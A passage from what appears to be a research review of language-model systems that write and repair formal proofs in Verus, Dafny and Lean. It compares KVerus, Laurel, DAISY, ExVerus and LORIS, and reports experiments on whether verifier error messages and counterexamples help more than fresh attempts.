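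The location of an error can matter as much as the text of its message. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a function checks whether one list occurs inside another, and its precondition requires the inner list to be no longer than the outer one. The loop condition subtracts the inner length from the outer length, and Verus reports a possible underflow there. The text alone suggests an arithmetic problem. Because the error is in a loop condition, KVerus classifies it as a loop problem and retrieves a passage explaining that Verus checks loops separately, without carrying over the function's preconditions. The model then repeats the precondition as a loop invariant, which fixes the error.

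Liu and colleagues compared KVerus with other methods on single-file tasks and on tasks from larger projects, where a proof may need definitions and lemmas from several files. All methods used Claude Sonnet 4.0, and the counts combine three runs.

| Method | Single-file tasks proved (of 313) | Project tasks proved (of 359) |
|---|---|---|
| KVerus | 251 | 183 |
| AutoVerus | 178 | – |
| Plain prompting with Verus's errors, up to ten repair queries | 139 | 16 |
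| AlphaVerus, a tree-search system | 78 | – |

AlphaVerus may be at a disadvantage here because its developers had not released their prompts, so Liu and colleagues had to write one. KVerus also used fewer than half as many tokens as AutoVerus.

On the project tasks, error messages helped little when the model lacked the definitions they referred to. With plain prompting, the model received Verus's errors and proved 4.5% of these tasks, compared with 51.0% for KVerus. Most of KVerus's advantage on the Asterinas memory manager came from supplying relevant code and lemmas. It proved 52 of the 166 tasks there, but only 10 without the code from other files and 7 without the lemma search.

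On single-file tasks, KVerus's lead over AutoVerus depends heavily on the version of Verus. With a release from March 2025, KVerus proved 254 tasks and AutoVerus 234. By August, Verus required an explicit `decreases` clause (an expression used to show that a loop terminates) in places where older examples had none. AutoVerus then proved only 178 tasks, while KVerus, with its updated documentation, still proved 251. On Verus-Bench, the 150 tasks that Yang and colleagues created for AutoVerus, its specialized agents no longer had an advantage over plain prompting with errors, at least with this model and the August release. AutoVerus proved 87 tasks and plain prompting 89.

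Removing all the Verus documentation cut the number of tasks KVerus proved from 54 to 4 in one set of 85 single-file tasks. But KVerus uses the documentation to write the first proof as well as to repair it, and Liu and colleagues did not separately test the effect of matching documentation to errors. They also did not compare repair with fresh attempts by the same system.

### Laurel: finding where an assertion belongs

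Failed assertions were the most common errors in AutoVerus's repair loop and among the hardest to fix. Xie and Wang (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, report a similar difficulty with newer models. They took detailed Verus proofs, removed all annotations of one kind and asked ten models to restore them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69% on loop invariants, 52% on lemmas and 40% on assertions, and most of the other models also did worst on assertions. The scores are based mainly on another model's judgement of whether the restored steps have the right meaning, so they are not rates of successful verification.

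When an assertion is missing, the model must work out both what to assert and where to put it. A loop invariant has an obvious place, but an assertion can go almost anywhere, and it helps only if it comes after the facts it depends on are available and before the condition that fails.

Mugnier and colleagues found that GPT-4o often chose the wrong place. One of their examples concerns a function that splits a string such as "123.456" into "123" and ".456". The lemma states that this works for any string of digits s₁, followed by a dot and a second string s₂. Its proof is by induction and calls the lemma again on s₁ without its first digit. Dafny reports that it cannot prove the postcondition on the `else` branch, which contains the recursive call. The missing step is that the whole string equals its first digit followed by everything else:

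```dafny
assert s1 + "." + s2 == [s1[0]] + (s1[1..] + "." + s2);
```

The right assertion connects the original string with the shorter one in the recursive call. Given the code and the error message, GPT-4o instead asserted that the first character was a digit, or that s₂ was not empty. It put these assertions in places where even the right one would not have helped.

Laurel chooses where to insert the assertion by analysing the error message and the structure of the code. It finds the condition that failed, then the latest point before it where an assertion can use all the relevant facts and local variables. If the message also identifies a branch, Laurel considers only positions inside that branch. In the example, the postcondition applies at the end of the lemma, but the message points to the `else` branch, so Laurel puts a placeholder at the end of that branch. It then gives the model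 the marked code and six assertions from similar proofs in the same project.

Mugnier and colleagues tested this on more than 140 assertions from three Dafny projects maintained at Amazon. They removed one assertion at a time and kept the cases where the proof then failed. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each.

| Prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Code only | 6.2% |
| Code and error message | About 15% |
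| Code with placeholder | 34.4% |
| Code with placeholder, and error message | 26.2% |
| Code and assertions from similar proofs | 46.8% |
| Code with placeholder and randomly chosen assertions | 51.7% |
| Code with placeholder and assertions from similar proofs (Laurel) | 56.6% |

Adding the error message to the prompt more than doubled the success rate when the model itself had to find where the assertion should go. When Laurel had already used the message to choose the location, adding the message to the prompt lowered the rate from 34.4% to 26.2%. Mugnier and colleagues suggest that the message made the model's attempts less varied and led it to repeat the failed postcondition as an assertion, which gives the solver no new information. The drop was about a dozen tasks in one run of one model, mostly from one of the three projects, so it may not hold more widely. The gain from the placeholder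 is much larger and appears in all three projects.

Examples from the same project helped even more than the placeholder, and randomly chosen examples helped nearly as much as similar ones. Such examples can introduce the model to functions and naming conventions that don't appear in the failing lemma or the error message. In one failed case, the model proposed an assertion that was correct except that it called `inferArith`, which did not exist, when the project had `inferArith1` and `inferArith2`.

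### DAISY: combining the verifier's message with the model's judgement

Laurel handles one missing assertion at a time, mostly in lemmas. Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026), in *DAISY*, extended the approach to ordinary program code and to proofs with several assertions missing. They compared five ways of choosing where to put them:

- Laurel's rules for interpreting Dafny's error messages.
- An extended set of rules, which also covers loop invariants, timeouts, values that break the limits of their type, and elements missing from a required domain.
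- A language model that reads the code and the error message and suggests one or more positions.
- The same model with three examples of earlier repairs.
- All the positions from the extended rules and from the model with examples.

A model then proposes up to ten assertions for each position, and DAISY checks them with Dafny. If there are several positions, DAISY tries each assertion on its own and also tries the first suggestions for all positions together, the second suggestions together, and so on.

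Silva and colleagues took programs from DafnyBench, a collection of verified Dafny programs, and removed one assertion in 236 cases and two in 184, keeping only cases where verification then failed. As an upper reference point, they also gave the model the original positions of the removed assertions. The table shows the percentage of programs verified with Claude Haiku 4.5 and, for the more promising methods, Claude Opus 4.5.

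| Positions chosen by | One missing, Haiku | Two missing, Haiku | One missing, Opus | Two missing, Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurel's rules | 52.5 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Extended rules | 57.6 | 3.3 | 75.4 | 6.0 |
| Model | 49.2 | 9.8 | – | – |
| Model with examples | 53.4 | 9.8 | 78.0 | 33.2 |
| Extended rules and model with examples | 67.4 | 14.1 | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Original positions | 71.6 | 26.1 | 91.1 | 65.2 |

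With one assertion missing, the extended rules and the model with examples gave similar results. The rules return only one position, which limits them when two assertions are missing. Opus could suggest several positions and verified 33.2% of these programs, compared with 6.0% with the rules.

Combining the rules with the model worked best because they make different mistakes. Silva and colleagues counted a position as valid if putting the original assertion there made the program verify. With Haiku, the extended rules found a valid position in 72% of cases, the model with examples in 61% and the combination in 80%. In one program, a test sorts an array and then asserts the sorted result, which Dafny cannot prove. The rules put the new assertion just before the one that failed, but it had to come before the call to the sorting method so that it could describe the array's original contents.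 The model chose that position.

The combined method also gets more attempts, with up to ten more assertions to test for each additional position, so some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts rather than from better positions. The model also received Dafny's error message, so the comparison is between two ways of using the message and doesn't include a version without it.

Opus repaired only 35.9% of the programs with two missing assertions, far below the 74% or so expected if it could find each assertion independently with an 86% chance of success. Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of finding both positions, since using the original positions raised the rate to 65.2%. The assertions may also depend on each other, so that neither makes sense alone. DAISY's limited search misses some further repairs because it never tries the model's first suggestion for one position together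 with its third for the other.

DAISY does not show the model what went wrong with a rejected assertion. Silva and colleagues found that several of its failures were nearly correct, including assertions with the right structure but a constant that was off by one. Showing the model the new error and letting it try again might repair some of these.

### Results by number of feedback rounds

Of these systems, AutoVerus has the most detailed record of repair rounds. Its repair loop solved 37 tasks in a median of two iterations and an average of 3.5. Only two tasks needed more than eight, so when repair worked, it usually worked early. Yang and colleagues did not continue the same tasks with fresh attempts instead of repair, so it is unclear whether the later iterations were a good use of the budget. Their equal-budget comparison with repeated sampling covers the whole system rather than repair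 alone.

In the original DafnyBench study, models had to fill in all the missing annotations, and a model that failed received the full error message for its next attempt, according to Yang and colleagues. Silva and colleagues give the best reported success rate as 68%. More than a quarter of the tasks needed no annotations, and the overall figure does not separate the effect of the error messages from that of extra attempts. Silva and colleagues also cite a tool by Faria, Trigo and Abreu that generates loop invariants for Dafny. It verified 92% of its test cases on the first attempt, which left little room for improvement, and 95% within five attempts.

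In one of Laurel's experiments, GPT-4o first saw only the code, and if its assertion failed, it received the error message and tried again. It solved 29.6% of the tasks this way, compared with 6.2% when given ten attempts without feedback. Mugnier and colleagues warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the second try effectively doubles the number of attempts.

However, the extra attempts cannot explain most of the difference. Ten more fresh attempts should solve about as many tasks as the first ten, including some of the same ones, so twenty should solve at most about 12.4% of the tasks, less than half the rate with feedback. This is evidence that repair can beat the same number of fresh attempts, at least when the fresh attempts are as weak as these. But the error message may not be responsible, because the second prompt also followed up on a failed assertion. With the placeholder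 alone, GPT-4o solved 34.4% in ten attempts without feedback, so a better first prompt helped it more than a round of repair.

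## Counterexamples when the error message does not show the cause

When Verus reports "invariant not satisfied at end of loop body", the model should replace the invariant if it is false. If the invariant is true but cannot be proved from the current invariants, the model should keep it and add another fact. Like Dafny's message about a failed postcondition, this message does not show which is the case.

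Stating the failed condition in logical terms does not solve the problem. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025), the feedback included the exact condition the verifier rejected, for example that the facts known before the loop must imply the invariant. With this feedback, GPT-4o repaired 6% of 420 incorrect invariants.

### What a counterexample adds

The conditions Verus has to prove have the form "A implies C". For the error above, A is the statement that all the invariants and the loop condition hold at the start of a pass, and C is the statement that the invariant in question still holds at the end. A counterexample is a program state (a concrete value for each variable) that satisfies A and violates C.

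Suppose x starts at 0, y starts at 1, and each pass of a long loop adds y to x. Verus would reject either of these invariants on its own:

- **x ≥ 0.** A counterexample is x = 0 and y = −1, which gives x = −1 after one pass. The program never reaches this state because y is always 1. The invariant is true, and adding y = 1 as a second invariant makes it provable.
- **x ≤ 5.** A counterexample is x = 5 and y = 1, which gives x = 6. The program reaches this state after five passes, so the invariant is false and no additional fact can save it.

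The two cases differ in whether the program can reach the counterexample state. If it can, the invariant is false; otherwise, the counterexample proves only that the current invariants are too weak, and the failing invariant may still be false. For the second invariant, a solver could also have returned x = 5 and y = 3, another state the program never reaches. If the condition is true and the solver merely failed to prove it, no counterexample exists.

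### Why Verus's own solver output is little use

SMT solvers can produce counterexamples. In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to get one from Z3, the solver behind Verus, for a short function that finds the largest number in an array. Verus turned the proof into a query of 7,083 lines, and Z3 returned "unknown" and a log of 3,130 lines.

A manual search of the log found a partial state with an array of 1,681 elements, `i` equal to 537 and most of the elements unspecified. One internal variable, `Poly!val!31`, had a huge arbitrary value and represented an array element. Verus discards much of the program's structure and adds its own variables when it writes the query, so the values can't be reliably translated back. The query also contains many statements about "all" or "some" values, which often make Z3 stop without an answer. Verus's developers have decided to stop supporting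 counterexamples because the values were misleading.

### How ExVerus finds and uses counterexamples

ExVerus, the system that Yang, Sun and colleagues built, has the language model write a much smaller query instead. It starts with a proof from AutoVerus's first prompt and then runs up to ten rounds of repair:

1. **Write a query.** The model writes a short Python script that asks Z3 for states violating the failed condition. The script keeps the program's variable names, includes only the relevant annotations and uses small fixed sizes, such as an array of length 2. It asks for up to ten different states. If it fails or finds too few, the model tries again.
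2. **Validate the states.** For invariant errors, ExVerus copies the loop body into a separate function, sets the variables to the proposed values and turns the invariants into assertions before and after the body. Verus then checks this function. For an "end of loop body" error, the first assertions must pass and a later one must fail.
3. **Classify the failure.** The model judges whether the program can reach the states. If it can, the model should label the invariant a "wrong fact". If it can't, the label should be "too weak".
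4. **Write repairs.** The model receives the states, its own explanation and examples of similar repairs, and writes five candidates. One prompt is for replacing or relaxing a false invariant, and another is for strengthening a weak set.
5. **Choose a candidate.** If Verus accepts one, the task is finished. Otherwise, for an invariant error, ExVerus keeps the candidate that blocks the most validated counterexamples, meaning that those states no longer cause the failure.

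The validation in step 2 covers a single pass through the loop. It confirms that a state breaks the invariant, but the model has to judge in step 3 whether the program can reach that state.

The loop in the find-maximum example looks roughly like this:

```rust
let mut max = nums[0];
let mut i: usize = 1;
while i < nums.len()
    invariant
        1 <= i <= nums.len(),
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < i ==> nums[k] <= max,
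        exists|j: int| 0 <= j < i ==> nums[j] == max,
    decreases nums.len() - i,
{
    if nums[i] > max { max = nums[i]; }
    i = i + 1;
}
```

Verus rejects the third invariant, which is supposed to state that `max` equals one of the elements examined so far. For an array of length 2, the small query returned `nums = [-1, -1]`, `i = 1` and `max = 0`.

Suppose `j` can only be 0 or 1, the two positions in the array. At the start of the pass, the invariant holds only because position 1 is outside the examined range. The premise `0 <= j < i` is therefore false for `j = 1`, and an implication with a false premise is true. The loop body then leaves `max` at 0 and raises `i` to 2. Both positions are now in range and neither contains 0, so the invariant fails.

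The program can never reach this state, because `max` starts as an element of the array and only ever changes to another element. The model therefore classified the invariants as too weak. A suitable repair is to replace the implication with "and":

```rust
exists|j: int| 0 <= j < i && nums[j] == max,
```

This invariant rules out the counterexample because no examined element equals 0 at the start of the pass. It holds before the loop with `j = 0`. Each pass preserves it because `max` either keeps its old value or takes the value of the element just examined. When the loop ends, `i` equals the array's length, so `max` is in the array and, by the second invariant, no element is larger. University at Buffalo's *array max*, a teaching example, uses the same facts to prove this loop and writes its "exists" with "and".

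The model had reached the right label without finding the mistake. In its explanation, it described the third invariant as correct and attributed the failure to the others. The counterexample was also inexact, because `j` can be any integer in Verus, and `j = -1` makes the original invariant true in every state. Verus had therefore failed to prove an invariant that was true but useless. The simplified query still exposed the missing fact, that `max` must come from the array.

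Yang, Sun and colleagues also describe an invariant that was false. A program keeps a running total in `sum[0]` and sets it to 0 during the first pass through the loop. The model proposed the invariant `sum[0] <= i`, which can fail before the loop because `sum[0]` may start with any value. ExVerus found the reachable states `sum = [1]` and `sum = [2]` with `i = 0`, and changed the invariant to apply only when `i > 0`. AutoVerus, which worked from Verus's error message, failed to fix the same error in 16 attempts.

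### Comparison with AutoVerus and plain repair

Yang, Sun and colleagues tested ExVerus with five models on 309 tasks from VerusBench, which was created for AutoVerus, and from DafnyBench, LeetCode and HumanEval. AutoVerus has a separate repair agent for each type of error. The table gives the percentage of tasks proved by AutoVerus, then the percentage proved by ExVerus.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
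|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench (146) | 24.7 / 71.9 | 39.0 / 51.4 | 51.4 / 71.9 | 32.2 / 74.7 | 75.3 / 88.4 |
| DafnyBench (67) | 76.1 / 88.1 | 79.1 / 88.1 | 86.6 / 95.5 | 77.6 / 95.5 | 95.5 / 95.5 |
| LeetCode (28) | 10.7 / 10.7 | 7.1 / 10.7 | 10.7 / 10.7 | 10.7 / 25.0 | 14.3 / 28.6 |
| HumanEval (68) | 14.7 / 17.6 | 14.7 / 14.7 | 16.2 / 22.1 | 20.6 / 30.9 | 27.9 / 41.2 |

These percentages correspond to 943 successes out of 1,545 for ExVerus and 682 for AutoVerus, which gives the paper's headline figure of 38% more tasks. The gap is widest on VerusBench and close to zero for several models on the harder sets.

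AutoVerus is a weak baseline here because its prompts fit the error messages of an August 2024 release of Verus. With GPT-4o, it proved 75.3% of VerusBench on that release and 52.7% on the July 2025 release used to test ExVerus. The main results give 39.0% for what appears to be the same setup. If 52.7% is the fairer figure, AutoVerus did slightly better than ExVerus with GPT-4o.

Plain repair from Verus's error messages is a more useful baseline. It succeeded 838 times, so ExVerus's lead over it is about 13%. On VerusBench, plain repair beat AutoVerus with all five models.

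ExVerus's often-quoted cost of $0.04 per task is for DeepSeek-V3.1. AutoVerus cost $0.17 with the same model and took about four times as long. With GPT-4o, ExVerus cost $0.42 per task and AutoVerus $0.69, but ExVerus was slightly slower. Yang, Sun and colleagues give no cost for plain repair, which doesn't need the extra model calls for queries, classification and multiple candidates. Some of ExVerus's 13% lead may therefore come from a larger budget.

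### No experiment isolates the counterexamples

Yang, Sun and colleagues do not report an experiment that removes the counterexamples and keeps the rest of ExVerus: the classification, the specialized prompts and the choice among candidates. Measuring what the counterexamples contribute would require such an experiment.

The main ablation keeps the counterexamples but skips validation and has the model repair the proof directly. This version had 869 successes, only 31 more than plain repair, even though its prompt also contained expert advice for each type of error. On VerusBench it did worse than plain repair with two of the five models. The full system gained another 74 successes, so most of its advantage depends on what it does with the counterexamples, and showing them to the model seems to achieve little by itself.

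In a second test, Yang, Sun and colleagues varied the number of counterexamples. They used 187 proofs with one faulty invariant each and allowed a single round of repair. ExVerus fixed 106 proofs with up to ten counterexamples and 100 with one. This small difference doesn't show how many it would fix with none.

Counterexamples may be more useful for choosing among repairs. In the same test, Verus accepted 64% of the candidate repairs that blocked at least one counterexample and 39% of those that blocked none. But blocking is an imperfect guide, because deleting the failing invariant also blocks every counterexample to it, even when the rest of the proof needs that invariant.

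Two other systems come closer to isolating the effect of richer feedback. *InvWeaver* (2026) generates invariants for programs with several interacting loops. When verification fails, it works backwards through the code to find what must hold earlier for the invariant to hold later. In one ablation, the model was told only which invariant properties had failed, and results were worse with all three models tested, including GPT-5.5. But this version also lacked the mechanism for updating related invariants, so the feedback was not the only difference.

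*Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, an anonymous submission to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, describes a model trained to write a counterexample, without using a solver, before each Verus repair. Its first-attempt success rate was 11.2 percentage points higher than that of a version that explains the failure in ordinary prose. This is the closest published test of the counterexample format. But it compares two kinds of diagnosis in a specially trained model, and a frozen model given solver-generated states might respond differently.

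### Checking the model's argument instead

A counterexample shows where an invariant fails, but the model still has to find the mistake in the reasoning that led to the invariant. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, a system that looks for this mistake in the model's reasoning. LORIS generates invariants for C programs with a single loop and checks them with the verifier Frama-C.

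In one example, a counter j runs from 1 to m, and each pass either adds 1 to a variable a or subtracts 1. The task is to prove that a ends between −m and m. GPT-4o correctly proposed the loop invariants −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1 and j ≥ 1, but it left out j ≤ m + 1, so Frama-C could not prove the final claim. GPT-4o was told only that its invariants were insufficient, and it replaced the useful bound on a with −m ≤ a ≤ m, which a pass of the loop does not preserve.

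LORIS instead prompts the model to prove the failed condition step by step in ordinary language. In this case, the model wrote that j > m when the loop ends, then substituted j = m + 1. A separate session translates each step into a logical implication, which Z3 checks. Z3 rejected "j > m implies j = m + 1", so LORIS returned that step to the model with the reason, and the model added the missing limit.

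A counterexample could have exposed the same gap. The state m = 1, j = 3 and a = 2 satisfies the proposed invariants but violates the final claim. The model would have to notice from this state that j can never be 3, whereas the faulty step already contains the equation that the invariants don't support.

Li and colleagues compared LORIS with two systems that give the model counterexamples, running each five times on 460 programs. All three had the same limits of ten minutes and 150,000 tokens per run. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

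| System | Programs solved at least once | Successful runs | Tokens per success (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORIS | 445 | 93.1% | 8,296 / 2,738 |
| LaM4Inv | 414 | 84.6% | 4,477 / 666 |
| Clause2Inv | 409 | 84.9% | 2,344 / 406 |

LORIS also solved the most programs with each of the other four models, although Clause2Inv had a slightly higher share of successful runs with GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues conclude that feedback on reasoning works better than counterexamples. Their comparison can't establish this, because the other systems also differ from LORIS in how they assemble invariants from partial answers.

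The results also do not separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the extra attempts. With GPT-4.1, 882 of LORIS's 2,141 successful runs succeeded only after at least one round of feedback. Li and colleagues did not test how many of these would have succeeded with the same number of fresh attempts, or with feedback that identified only the failed condition.

A successful LORIS run with GPT-4.1 cost about $0.038 on average. This figure is not comparable to ExVerus's $0.04 because it leaves out failed runs, and LORIS's programs contain only one loop and no arrays or pointers.

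### When the feedback is wrong

An incorrect counterexample can waste attempts or lead the model to discard something correct, but it cannot make Verus accept an invalid proof, because Verus still checks every repair.

ExVerus prompts the model to prefer a query with a solution over a fully faithful one, so the query may omit a fact that would rule out the counterexample. Validation can catch this for invariant errors, but ExVerus doesn't validate counterexamples for failed assertions or postconditions. A failed assertion may also have no counterexample if the solver only needed a hint. These problems may partly explain why ExVerus did poorly on the 33 VerusBench tasks whose proofs require assertions. With GPT-4o, it proved 6 of them, while AutoVerus, which has detailed instructions for assertions, proved 13.

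A genuine counterexample can also lead to the wrong fix if the model is wrong about whether the program can reach it. In the earlier example with x ≥ 0, a model that treated y = −1 as reachable would delete a true invariant instead of adding y = 1.

The risk is greater when the model invents the counterexample without running a solver. *Curriculum Proof Repair* gives an example of a binary search in the sorted array [1, 3, 5]. A faulty invariant states that every element from position `high` onwards is greater than the target. With `high` equal to 2 and a target of 3, the model claimed that the invariant failed at position 1, which the invariant does not cover. These values did not show how to repair the invariant. A target of 5 would have exposed the mistake, because the element at position 2 equals the target and the invariant should cover only the positions after `high`.

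LORIS can mistranslate the model's argument. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. Some of the faulty translations turned the program's update x = x + 1 into an equation, which has no solution. The model may then receive an error for a sound step. LORIS reports all the errors it finds so that a false alarm does not hide a real error.

Even accurate feedback can fail to show whether an invariant should be strengthened or weakened. In one of LORIS's failures, the model had proposed the invariant j = 2k + 2 or k = 0. The invariant was true, but the proof also needed it to specify which case applied, depending on the variable `flag`. After receiving feedback that the loop did not provably preserve the invariant, the model weakened or deleted it instead of adding the condition on `flag`.

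## Controlled tests of whether error messages help

The success rate of a repair loop would rise with every round even if the error messages were useless, because each round is another attempt. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that the model is learning from its mistakes. Li and Li measured this effect by running a repair loop in Lean that replaced each failed proof and its error message in the prompt with a sentence of random dictionary words. Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, had solved its problem in 1 of 110 runs after the first attempt, 30 after eight attempts and 66 after 64 attempts.

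*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) gives an example from program repair. A small coding model solved 56.6% of its tasks at the first attempt and 68.8% after up to eight rounds of repair with test results in the prompt. With up to eight fresh attempts instead of the repairs, it solved 74.9%.

### The comparisons a test needs

A repair prompt usually adds four things to the theorem: an instruction to try again, a notice that the last attempt failed, the failed proof and the error message. To find out what the message contributes, a test has to vary these separately:

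- **Fresh attempts.** The model gets the theorem and the instruction, with no trace of earlier failures. This baseline requires random sampling, since a model that always picks its most probable next token would write the same proof every time.
- **A bare failure notice.** The prompt mentions that an earlier attempt failed and gives no details, which amounts to the accept/reject signal in words.
- **The failed proof alone.** Comparing this with the bare notice shows the effect of having the failed proof in the prompt.
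- **The error message alone.** This shows whether the message is any use to a model that cannot see the proof it refers to.
- **The failed proof and its error message.** This is ordinary repair, to be compared with the failed proof alone.
- **A wrong-message control.** The prompt contains an error message from another problem instead of the true one. If the model does just as well, the benefit came from having some error text in the prompt, and the information in the message was irrelevant.

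The control is stricter if the wrong message has the same general type and length as the true one. Otherwise the model might do better with the true message only because it was shorter, or because it indicated a syntax error rather than an unfinished proof.

### One round of repair

Li and Li started with 167 problems from the miniF2F test set that Qwen rarely solved, including 132 with no recorded success in an earlier screening run. Each problem came with one failed proof and Lean's error message for it. Qwen wrote four new proofs per problem for each version of the prompt, and a problem counted as solved if Lean accepted at least one. Each problem's failed proof stayed the same across prompts, so the results differ only because of the prompt and random variation in sampling.

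The same test was also run on DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller model trained specifically to write Lean proofs, using 137 of these problems and that model's own failed proofs. Both models' weights were frozen, and Qwen's thinking mode was off. In the table, every row from the third onwards includes both the instruction and the failure notice.

| Added to the theorem | Qwen: solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover: solved of 137 |
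|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 29 |
| Instruction only (fresh attempts) | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| True message | 41 | 30 |
| Random wrong message | 39 | 32 |
| Matched wrong message | 47 | 32 |
| Failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and true message | 40 | 12 |
| Failed proof and random wrong message | 26 | 16 |
| Failed proof and matched wrong message | 27 | 12 |
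| Another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Error messages helped Qwen repair its failed proofs. Adding the true message to the failed proof raised the number of problems solved from 18 to 40, a gain of 13.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 19.2). A matched wrong message raised it only to 27, which is 7.8 points lower than with the true message (1.8 to 13.8), so most of the benefit depended on having the right message.

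This was still no better than starting afresh. Fresh attempts solved 45 problems, 3.0 points more than repair, but the difference is too small to be sure of (the interval for repair minus fresh attempts is −8.4 to +2.4). Lean accepted nearly as many of Qwen's repairs (106 of 668) as of its fresh attempts (110 of 668), but the successful repairs covered fewer problems.

Error messages did not measurably help DeepSeek-Prover, which solved 14 problems when given only the failed proof and 12 when the true message was added. For this model, repair was also clearly worse than fresh attempts, by 16.1 points (10.2 to 22.6).

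Without the failed proof in the prompt, true messages did no better than wrong ones on either model. For a more precise estimate on Qwen, Li and Li drew 16 attempts per problem with each kind of message. They estimated that four attempts would solve 22.5% of the problems with true messages and 20.8% with random wrong ones, a difference of 1.7 percentage points (−2.1 to 5.6). This is unsurprising, because an error message about a particular line is of little use when the prompt doesn't include that line.

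Whether repair appears to help depends heavily on the baseline prompt. Without any feedback, Qwen solved 15 problems when given the theorem alone and 45 when also instructed to "Produce a correct, complete proof." Repair solved 40, so a researcher who used the theorem alone as the baseline would have seen repair do much better.

Other changes of wording also had effects that are hard to explain. With the failure notice but not the instruction, 46 problems were solved, but with both, only 33 were. The highest score for any single Qwen prompt was 49, from the instruction preceded by "Ennui inward evacuates catchier sequel tubing lubbers." Four other strings of random words gave between 42 and 48. A difference of a few problems between prompts is therefore weak evidence about the value of their content.

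The benefit of the error message also depended on the wording. With the instruction in place, adding the true message to the failed proof raised the number of problems Qwen solved from 18 to 40. When Li and Li removed the instruction, adding the message raised it from 23 to 28.

### Models copy their failed proofs

Adding the failed proof alone made both models solve fewer problems. Qwen solved 33 problems when the prompt contained only the instruction and failure notice, but 18 when it also contained the failed proof. DeepSeek-Prover fell from 35 to 14.

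Both models often repeated the failed proof. Apart from comments and spacing, 16.6% of Qwen's new proofs and 60.8% of DeepSeek-Prover's were identical to the failed one in the prompt, so they could not pass. Copying also made the attempts less varied. DeepSeek-Prover's four attempts at a problem contained 3.89 different proofs on average when the prompt left out the failed proof and 2.16 when the prompt included it.

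To test whether the harm came simply from having a long piece of faulty Lean code in the prompt, Li and Li replaced the model's own failed proof with a failed proof of another theorem. Exact copies of the model's own failed proof fell to 0.6% of attempts for Qwen and 1.6% for DeepSeek-Prover. Success recovered to 42 and 33 problems, respectively, about 14 percentage points higher for each model than with its own failed proof. These results count against the idea that any faulty proof would do the same harm, but the replacement proofs were not matched for length or type of error, so this control is looser than the matched wrong messages.

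Copying probably explains part of the harm, though the experiment does not prove this. With the true error message, Qwen produced fewer exact copies (76 instead of 111) and more accepted proofs (106 instead of 36). Even if all 35 avoided copies had become accepted proofs, they would account for only half of the gain of 70. The share of near-copies did not change. Qwen apparently stayed about as close to the failed proof as before but made better changes to it.

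In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) directly measured the tendency to repeat failed attempts in six much smaller models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models had to call software tools, and the prompt included a failed call and its error message. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, most of the increase remained, and the presence of the failed call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. These models did not write proofs, but the result suggests why a clear error message may fail to stop a model from repeating itself.

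### Sixty-four attempts

A model might need more than one round of error messages to reach a working proof, so Li and Li ran repair loops of up to 64 attempts. They tested each model on 11 problems, only two of which were the same for both models, and ran each problem ten times. Each new prompt contained the earlier failures, and the software dropped the oldest ones to stay within a limit of roughly 24,500 characters. In later rounds, the prompt typically contained the last seven failed proofs and their messages for Qwen, and the last 18 for DeepSeek-Prover.

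For fresh attempts, each model wrote 640 proofs per problem. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The table gives the success rate after 64 attempts.

| Earlier failures shown in the prompt | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
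|---|---|---|
| None (fresh attempts) | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Failed proofs | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and true messages | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and random wrong messages | 26.4% | 22.7% |
| Failed proofs and matched wrong messages | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| True messages only | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Matched wrong messages only | 57.3% | 81.8% |

With only 11 problems per model, the uncertainty is large. These are the main differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

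| Comparison after 64 attempts | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Repair with true messages, minus fresh attempts | −18.3 (−41.8 to +5.3) | −50.7 (−66.4 to −34.5) |
| Repair without messages, minus fresh attempts | −40.1 (−62.2 to −17.0) | −50.7 (−67.6 to −33.6) |
| Repair with true messages, minus repair without messages | +21.8 (+10.9 to +32.7) | 0.0 (−3.6 to +3.6) |
| Repair with true messages, minus repair with matched wrong ones | +23.6 (+12.7 to +35.5) | +1.8 (−5.5 to +9.1) |
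| True messages only, minus fresh attempts | +0.8 (−13.2 to +16.4) | −8.0 (−26.2 to +6.5) |
| True messages only, minus matched wrong messages only | +6.4 (−6.4 to +19.1) | −14.5 (−30.0 to −2.7) |

The true messages nearly doubled Qwen's success rate at repair, and wrong messages gave no such benefit. Repair did about as well as fresh attempts at first, with success rates of 25.5% and 23.8% respectively after four attempts. It then improved more slowly, reaching 40.0% after 32 attempts, compared with 55.8% for fresh attempts. Many of the later rounds were wasted because 65.7% of Qwen's attempts in this condition exactly repeated an earlier proof. That share was 73.9% without error messages and zero when the prompt contained only error messages.

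DeepSeek-Prover again gained nothing from the messages when its failed proofs were in the prompt. When the proofs were absent, wrong messages seem to have helped it more than true ones (last row of the table). This difference is probably due to chance in the sample, since only six of the 11 problems contributed to it and a stricter randomization test gave p = 0.063.

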